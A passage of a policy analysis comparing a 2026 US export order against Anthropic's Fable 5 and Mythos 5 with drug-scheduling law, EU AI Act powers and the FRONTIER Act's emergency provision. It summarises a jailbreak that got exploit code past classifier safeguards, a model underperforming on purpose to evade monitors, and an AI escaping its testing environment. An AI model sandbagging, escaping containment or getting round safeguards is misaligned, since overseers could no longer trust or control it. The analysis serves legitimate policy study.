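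The second step has the weakest legal basis. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's best available reply, that a rival could "distill" the model by collecting huge numbers of answers and training its own system on them. But the export rules exclude the machine-readable form of a program from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

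The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests another argument for Commerce in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He reasons that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might be controlled technology. That theory fits the danger better, but the letter named the two models and no particular kind of answer. The letter also applied to every foreign national in the world under a regulation about military intelligence in a short list of countries, a step Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

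Officials feared a bypass that anyone could type in, but because the order relied on export law, the letter as written left Americans free to use the bypass. The order stopped it only because Anthropic could not tell its American users from its foreign ones.

### What the evidence showed

The Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities through prompting. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on June 12, described the method as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It called the results minor and the vulnerabilities already known. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reported the exploit code.

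By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. It named eight of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the specific findings that alarmed the government added almost no risk, since an attacker could get them from other models.

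Anthropic ran those tests itself, but some outside experts supported its position. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the same things that ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

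However, comparing answers shows only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable, and someone else might have used a similar trick to get more. Fable runs on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. An official who heard that the public version's safeguards could be bypassed had reason to worry about what else people could get from it.

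Anthropic's answer depends on its classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic had set them to block many probably harmless requests as well, leaving what it calls a safety margin around the harmful ones. It argues that the Amazon method got into this margin but not past it. The evidence fits that account. Before release, government testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups spent a combined thousands of hours attacking the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. The government had therefore seen at least some of the evidence it needed to judge the claim.

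Lutnick's stated concern was diversion to foreign military intelligence. He did not say which military uses the models made possible, and a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026) said he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Suspected Chinese access may also have influenced the decision. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. No evidence for this suspicion has become public, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it with the company.

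Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency had also been pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered an order that part of the government already wanted for reasons that fixing the jailbreak would not address.

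In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that when he was asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in the department and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The remaining risk could still be too high, but someone would need to explain why.

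### How the order ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by June 14. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. The talks had stalled by June 16.

Lutnick first eased the order on June 26, when he let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned before the public one, Fable, probably because the government could name everyone who would get it. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

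The main technical change was a new classifier to detect the behavior described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding and debugging work than before. Anthropic opened a program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

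The legal terms covered much more than this one bypass. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick wrote in a June 30 letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, adds that Anthropic committed to look for security risks proactively, and that BIS had updated its evaluation of the diversion risk. The department reserved the right to reinstate the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". Separately, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research.

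Anthropic's repair is a first, rough example of a developer getting out of an emergency order by fixing the problem, which the drug record lacks. It is a poor model for a rescission condition, though, because nobody had stated the condition beforehand. On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what criteria would lead him to withdraw the requirement (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Anthropic learned what was required by negotiating. A company whose best products are offline has little bargaining power, and the government obtained promises about models that did not yet exist.

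### Acting at once, and what the critics wanted instead

The urgency is understandable because Fable was open to the public, and if the bypass did unlock Mythos-level hacking, each day of access gave attackers time to use it. Officials also say they tried persuasion first. One called export controls a last resort after "begging them for hours", according to a Politico report relayed by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of it would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, instead of dismissing it as isolated. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

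A voluntary pause of a few days might have avoided the order. But Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and the letter contained no specifics. One source's account of a 90-minute deadline also makes the offer to fix the problem look meaningless, since a repaired model was not back online until more than two weeks after the letter. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases, because every known safeguard has some narrow jailbreak.

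Anthropic wrote in its June 12 statement that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, Amodei had published an essay arguing for such a power, with protections against favoritism.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more hostile to government vetting. It considers FDA-style pre-approval a bad way to govern AI, but says even that would be better in some respects than the June order. A system set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons and let industry and scientists criticize and appeal its decisions. Cato argues that under the Anthropic order, outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough, and the company had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted.

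Cato treats the order as part of the voluntary testing system that President Trump had set up by executive order on June 2, under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The two are legally separate, but Kessler's testimony makes Cato's reading more plausible because it implies that the program is not very voluntary. Asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, he replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers stay outside the program, S&P Global reported.

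The order hurt other people too. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Security researchers complained that the ban delayed defensive work. Legion, a US litigation software company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) and Mayer Brown.

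### Was the order political?

The order readily drew suspicion because Anthropic was already fighting the administration. The company had refused Pentagon contract terms allowing any lawful use of its models, asking for exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. In late August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the label as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She called the government's evidence "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

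That ruling concerned the Pentagon and the president's ban on federal use, and did not directly address Commerce's reasons in June. But Commerce sent no such letter to developers whose models could reproduce the Amazon results, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out.

Some evidence counts against the view that the government meant to cripple Anthropic. The complaint came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about every lab's frontier models. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why only Anthropic got a letter, though it does not address the point that weaker models could do what Amazon had reported. Two weeks later OpenAI also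 faced pressure and limited its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, though this followed a government request before launch rather than an order after it. The order against Anthropic was also lifted quickly.

Most likely, officials who already distrusted Anthropic faced a real security scare and gave the company less benefit of the doubt than they might have given a rival. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. A published finding would have let him and others compare the stated reasons with the evidence.

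### The order beside section 811(h)

Commerce lifted its order 18 days after imposing it. Under section 811(h), the DEA would still have been in its 30-day waiting period, and Anthropic could have finished its repair before any ban began. But Fable would meanwhile have stayed open to the public with a known bypass. The drug law takes longer to impose a ban, but it is far more explicit about what must happen next.

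| | Temporary scheduling, 811(h) | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, judged on three factors | Unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence; interim control on emerging technology |
| Written reasons | Grounds published in the Federal Register | Private letter naming the risk without supporting facts |
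| Notice | At least 30 days | 90 minutes by phone, by Anthropic's account |
| Consultation | DEA must notify HHS and consider its comments | No interagency review |
| Scope | A substance or class, for everyone in the country | Two models from one company, for all foreign nationals |
| End date | Two years, with up to one more | None; "until further notice" |
| Review | No direct court review; a defendant can challenge the order in a criminal case | Private talks with officials; a customer's lawsuit |

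## Other emergency powers over AI models, in force and proposed

Besides letters like the one sent to Anthropic, export law gives the government a public, time-limited procedure for restricting new items, which it has used on AI software. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create an emergency power specifically for AI models. Of these powers, it is the most similar to temporary drug scheduling.

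### A temporary export classification

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau behind the June letter, keeps a list of goods, software and technology that may need an export license. Since 2012 it has also had a holding category for items that are not yet on the list but probably should be. This category is called the 0Y521 series, where Y stands for a letter showing the type of item, such as D for software. Commerce can add an item to the series, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, if the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or if foreign policy calls for control. Exporters then need a license to send it to any country except Canada.

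A classification lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, but only if the US government has asked the international groups that coordinate export controls to adopt a matching control. Any extension beyond three years requires the head of BIS to determine that it serves national security or foreign policy. If nobody acts, the item returns to the least restricted category, where items need no license for most destinations.

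In January 2020, BIS used the series to control AI software for training a neural network to find objects, such as vehicles or houses, in satellite images and similar data. The rule took effect on the day of publication, and BIS accepted comments afterward. It extended the classification in January 2021 and January 2022.

The BIS power closely resembles section 811(h). Both begin with a short-term control that can be extended only while the government works on a lasting one. Both set a three-year limit, though BIS can exceed it.

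The 2020 rule defined the software narrowly by listing the functions it had to have, so an exporter could compare a product with the list. A frontier model would be harder to define this way because it does thousands of things and may have a dangerous capability that nobody designed. An export classification also leaves Americans free to use the item within the United States, and it would not settle whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. But if Commerce had used such a classification in June, it would have had to publish a definition and an end date.

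### Voluntary review in the United States

The June 2 executive order on voluntary testing sets the government's early access to models at 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, a summary by the law firm Akin. Officials may therefore learn about a dangerous capability before the public can use it. But the order expressly rejects mandatory licensing and preclearance, so a developer doesn't need their approval to release the model.

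On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The auditors could find problems that government testers miss. But if a company refused to act on those findings, officials would still need a separate legal power, such as the export law they used in June.

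### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the Commission direct powers over general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The Act classifies the most capable of these models as having "systemic risk" and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

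The process can start with a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission's AI Office can then evaluate the model itself and demand access to it, including its source code. Under Article 93, where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission can ask the developer to:

- comply with its duties under the Act;
- reduce a systemic risk, if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about one;
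- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Act calls these requests, but a developer that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic's June negotiations ended in a similar arrangement, but the European procedure provides for one in advance.

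The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

Article 93 is an ordinary enforcement power that the Commission can also use in an emergency. Restrictions under it have no automatic end date. The Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern to request measures that reduce a risk, but a restriction or recall need only be necessary and appropriate. The power applies to models on the European market, so it would generally not cover a model that an American developer uses only internally.

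### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

Other proposals in 2026 included the AI Kill Switch Act, a Senate draft in September, recommendations in California and the outline of a SAFE AI Act in November. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4. The narrower FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, and they introduced it with four colleagues from both parties on July 23 (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

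The House sent the bill to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026). One of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models during testing, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. But Mark (2026) reported in *No AI regulation until next year* that on September 16 Energy and Commerce Committee chair Brett Guthrie would not commit to a date and said the vote might slip to 2027. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

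According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary on November 19 of an updated version of the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and said the full text would follow. The details of Section 8 may therefore change.

### The test in Section 8

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary must first find that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

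The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things:

1. giving help that is not publicly available toward making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
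2. carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
3. escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer could therefore use a textbook to show that its model's answer adds nothing new, but could not use another company's model under this exception. The developer could still argue that help from a rival's public model is "publicly available" under the first item on the list, and the bill doesn't make clear which reading is correct.

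An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this adds little, because it describes when the risk exists rather than when the harm would come. A model could meet the test today even if an attack would take a year to prepare. A court might read the phrase more strictly, since Congress would presumably add "imminent" for a reason. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion make the test more specific than the "imminent hazard" test in drug law, but officials would have to apply them to an event that has not happened.

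A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Section 8 covers anyone who has trained such a model or started to, regardless of the company's size. Officials could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation than the threshold, the emergency power won't cover those models until Congress changes the law.

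The bill would create licensed outside auditors, called independent verification organizations. Only "very large" developers would have to hire one. These are companies that over the previous three years had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

If new information or a newly emerged capability merely invalidates an earlier favorable assessment, the auditor has seven days to report it to the government and the developer. The developer then has another seven days to explain what it will do.

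Auditors would have good reason to report problems, because an auditor can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. A false alarm would mainly hurt the developer. The Secretary should therefore learn of dangers earlier, but will probably also receive some weak referrals.

The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts and main reasons behind it. If the Secretary has published relevant testing methods, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a department that has published none could issue an order without a technical assessment.

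The only official Section 8 requires the Secretary to consult is the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new subordinate whom the Secretary would appoint. The Secretary doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. The DEA doesn't need agreement from the department it consults either, but that department is separate from the DEA and has its own medical staff.

### Provisional and final orders

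The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination" before completing the finding. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

The Secretary must normally give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard before issuing a provisional order. The bill sets no minimum time for these steps. If the danger is too immediate to wait for them, the Secretary can skip them but must explain why in writing and promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem afterward.

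A final order requires the full written finding. It can only follow a provisional order that is still in effect, and only after the developer has had its chance at a hearing. The main deadlines are:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Secretary sends the order to Congress | 3 days after issuing it |
| Developer asks for a hearing | 10 days after receiving a provisional order |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after the request |
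| Provisional order ends | 45 days after the developer receives it, or sooner as described below |
| Secretary answers a request to lift an order | 14 days after receiving it |
| Final order ends | 90 days after issue, unless renewed |

A provisional order ends early if a final order replaces it. It also ends seven days after the Secretary's decision on a hearing, which gives the developer a reason to request one quickly. If the developer does so on the first day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the provisional order ends around day 38 instead of day 45.

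The deadlines also put pressure on the Secretary. If the developer asks for a hearing on time and the Secretary hasn't decided by day 45, the provisional order ends. The Secretary then can't issue a final order, because no provisional order is in effect. The Secretary also can't simply issue another provisional order, because the bill allows a second one on similar conduct only if the facts are materially different. Under drug law, a slow agency faces no comparable consequence until the temporary order runs out after two or three years.

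The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. Keeping a model restricted for two years, the length of a first DEA order, would take seven renewals.

### What an order can restrict

An order can cover all or part of what a developer does with a model. It can apply to certain users, uses or means of access, and it can depend on whether particular safeguards are in place. For instance, the Secretary could bar public access to a model while letting vetted security teams use it, or allow public access only while a certain filter is running.

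Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order still applies to the model after it is retrained, compressed or merged with other models. It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal workings. The company therefore could not avoid the order by making a small change and releasing the model under a new name.

The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts with them. It would probably cover a cloud company that kept serving the model for the developer, but it would not clearly cover a stranger who had already downloaded open weights or a rival that had independently trained its own model on that model's answers.

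Each order must name the developer and the model, describe the source of the danger "with reasonable particularity", set a timetable for compliance and state the conditions for ending the restriction. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must describe how. The Secretary can still issue an order when no fix is known.

The Secretary must lift an order, or the relevant part of it, once the stated conditions are met or once lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can apply for this, and the Secretary must answer in writing. After a refusal, the Secretary can summarily deny a later application that offers mostly the same facts.

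This is the rescission condition that the drug law and the June letter lacked. Its value depends on how the Secretary writes it. A developer can work toward blocking the reported technique in 99 percent of tests, but a requirement to show that the safeguards can't be bypassed could keep a model offline indefinitely.

### Review, penalties and exclusivity

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must give the developer all the information behind it. Section 8 has no exception for classified intelligence, which could be a serious problem in a case like the one in June, where suspicions about foreign access may have played a part. The Secretary can also choose the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own order.

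Courts could review a provisional order while it is in force only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. Once an order is final, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days, and the order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise. The court could overturn a final order that is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or unlawful. Appeals would go to the D.C. Circuit.

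Court review would come too late in a short emergency. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, and under Section 8 they could have begun and ended as a provisional order before any court reviewed them. During those weeks, the right to sue would matter less to the company than written reasons, a chance to fix the problem and conditions for lifting the order.

The public would also learn little at first, because the Secretary wouldn't have to publish provisional orders. Final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order would have to be published, with secrets removed. Four congressional committees would get a copy of every order, possibly with a classified annex, and a report at least twice a year on the use of the power.

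Breaking an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting separately. A person who willfully breaks one could face a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. Under the bill, the validity of a final order "may not be reexamined" in an enforcement action, and the criminal penalty is in the same subsection as the civil ones. A defendant might therefore be unable to argue that the order was unlawful, the one challenge that *Touby* left open to people charged under a temporary drug order.

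Under the exclusivity clause, Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction imposed for that reason would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. The clause is meant to keep the government from using a different law to avoid Section 8's safeguards.

The clause would work less well if officials gave a different reason. In June, Commerce cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, so it could argue that the clause did not apply to a similar letter. The developer could answer that diversion was a danger only because of what the model could do. It would help the developer that the clause covers restrictions based "in whole or in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, but the developer would still have to prove what officials were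 thinking.

### How close this is to temporary scheduling

Section 8 and section 811(h) both let one official act on limited evidence before a fuller process is complete. Both rely on the concept of imminent danger, require the official to consult an adviser who can't veto the order, limit early court review and set an end date for the order. The European power and the export letter don't combine all these features, and the 0Y521 series can't restrict use within the United States.

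Some of the differences follow from the four ways AI models differ from drugs. A model can change, so Section 8 requires the order to be lifted after a fix. Models have lawful users, so the restriction can be partial, whereas the DEA's emergency power only allows it to place a drug in Schedule I. Developers are few and easy to find, so the government can name one company in an order and warn it privately instead of announcing the plan publicly 30 days ahead.

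The largest difference is that a temporary drug order is meant to lead into ordinary scheduling, while Section 8 has no equivalent proceeding for an AI capability. When a final order nears its end, the Secretary can let it lapse or renew it, and no other body has to decide what the lasting rule should be.

That could make sense for a flaw that a developer can fix in weeks, but it would work poorly for a capability that will soon appear in every leading model, because the Secretary would have to keep issuing and renewing separate orders against each company. Each renewal would at least require new written reasons, and the developer could challenge it in court.

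### Objections to the bill

Much of the criticism has been about other parts of the FRONTIER Act, though it also bears on emergency orders.

Section 9 would stop states from imposing their own rules on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, called this displacement of state safeguards controversial in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. An online commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, argued that displacing state laws was risky when the federal version might not survive review.

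The sponsors answer in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* that the restriction is limited to subjects the federal law would itself cover. The summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI and their protections for minors. The June draft would have displaced state laws on model development more broadly than the July version, but only for three years unless Congress renewed it. The July version has no end date.

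Section 9 doesn't list emergency restrictions among the subjects it takes away from the states, and the exclusivity clause in Section 8 binds only federal officials. A state could therefore argue that it may still create its own emergency power. A developer would probably reply that such a power conflicts with the federal system, and a court would have to decide. The sponsors could avoid that dispute by adding one sentence to the bill.

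ARI and the commentary also object that the bill doesn't protect whistleblowers. The June draft had industry-wide protections, which the July bill dropped. An employee could still report a danger through the bill's confidential incident channel, but the company could fire them for it. This weakens the emergency power because smaller frontier developers would have no licensed auditor, and when a model exists only inside a company, an employee may be the only person able to warn the government in time.

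The Alliance for a Better Future, a supporter, praised the emergency power as "meaningful emergency response authority" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. In remarks published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Her example supports covering development and internal use, since a power limited to public releases would come too late for a model that causes harm during testing.

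## Deciding that a capability justifies an emergency order

The DEA's three factors suit a drug that people are already abusing. But officials deciding whether to use a power like Section 8 may have to judge an AI capability before anyone has misused it.

### Adapting the three factors

| DEA factor | Question about an AI capability | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| History and current pattern of abuse | Is the capability real and repeatable? | Repeated test runs, a second team's results, incidents |
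| Scope, duration and significance of abuse | Who can reach it, at what price and with how much skill? | Release terms, tests of the safeguards, running costs, security of the weights |
| Risk to public health | What harm could follow, and how soon? | Likely targets, the state of their defenses, what other models can do |

A drug's history of abuse shows that it does something people want. A new AI capability has no such history, so testers have to establish it through repeated trials. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested several models on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated office network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. That is enough to worry about, since an attacker can try again. An official would learn much less from a single success reported without the number of failures.

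Different groups may have different access to the same model. The public may get it with safeguards on, vetted security firms may get a more permissive version, and the developer's own staff may use it with even fewer restrictions. If the weights leak, thieves can run it with no safeguards. A finding should specify which group's access is the concern.

To answer the last question, officials have to explain how the capability found in a test could lead to someone being harmed. A model's success at breaking into a simulated office network doesn't by itself show that it could shut down a hospital, so an official worried about hospitals should explain the steps in between.

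### What the factors leave out

None of the three factors covers benefits. That matters little for drugs with no approved use, but much more for hacking skills, which defenders need too. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to look for mistakes in a test copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

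The same thing is happening on a much larger scale. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. An order that took the best models away from defenders would slow that work while attackers kept whatever tools they already had.

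Under the FRONTIER Act, outside auditors would judge whether a developer has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The bill does not require this comparison in the finding for an emergency order. The Secretary could still weigh the benefits, because the bill permits an emergency order without requiring one, but a finding that ignored the benefits to defenders would meet the legal test.

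An emergency decision could arguably leave out benefits. A developer could quickly list thousands of satisfied customers, and weighing the benefits to all of them would take time that officials may not have. Defenders may also gain less from AI than attackers do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

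A narrow duty, such as stating which defenders would lose access and what they could use instead, would avoid most of the delay. Officials could probably meet it in hours rather than weeks, and it would make them consider exempting defenders before cutting them off.

### Kinds of evidence

**Developer tests.** The developer usually sees a capability first. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before it released GPT-6 Astra, explained why the company had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on OpenAI's scale. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

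Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how well a model writes attack code for known flaws. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed that summer. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web file.

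This evidence is fairly credible because publishing it was against OpenAI's interest. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. A developer's reassurances need more checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concluded that without more specific, binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have a limited basis for judging whether developers' precautions are adequate.

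A poor test score is also weaker evidence than a good one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors catching it. This gives officials a reason not to treat a failed test as proof that a capability is absent, although it doesn't show that the model underperforms deliberately when unprompted.

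**Outside evaluations and reports.** An outside evaluator has less reason to flatter the product, though the developer may be paying for the work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
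| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The labels are therefore not a very good measure of what is difficult for a model, and it would be a mistake to use "solves hard challenges" as a legal test. The zeros at the top show that Astra still could not do some things in these tests.

Researchers and customers may also report a single worrying result, as Amazon did with Fable. Such a report can justify an urgent investigation, but it rarely shows how often the method works or whether other models would do the same.

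Testing models one at a time can also understate the danger, because an attacker could combine two models that each fail alone. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model continuing an attack that a different model had started, which saved time and money.

**Incidents.** A real attack is the strongest evidence of danger, but it usually arrives last and still needs interpreting. On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC said their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Many used cheap open models or bought access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. These incidents would support action against the resellers, but they would be weak evidence for taking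 the newest closed model offline.

### The Zero Energy test

Government evaluators can have a developer's access to a model while keeping some independence. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack on its own. AISI had built a weak route into earlier ranges for models to find, but it put none into Zero Energy, which represents the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and the NCSC reviewed its design.

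| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

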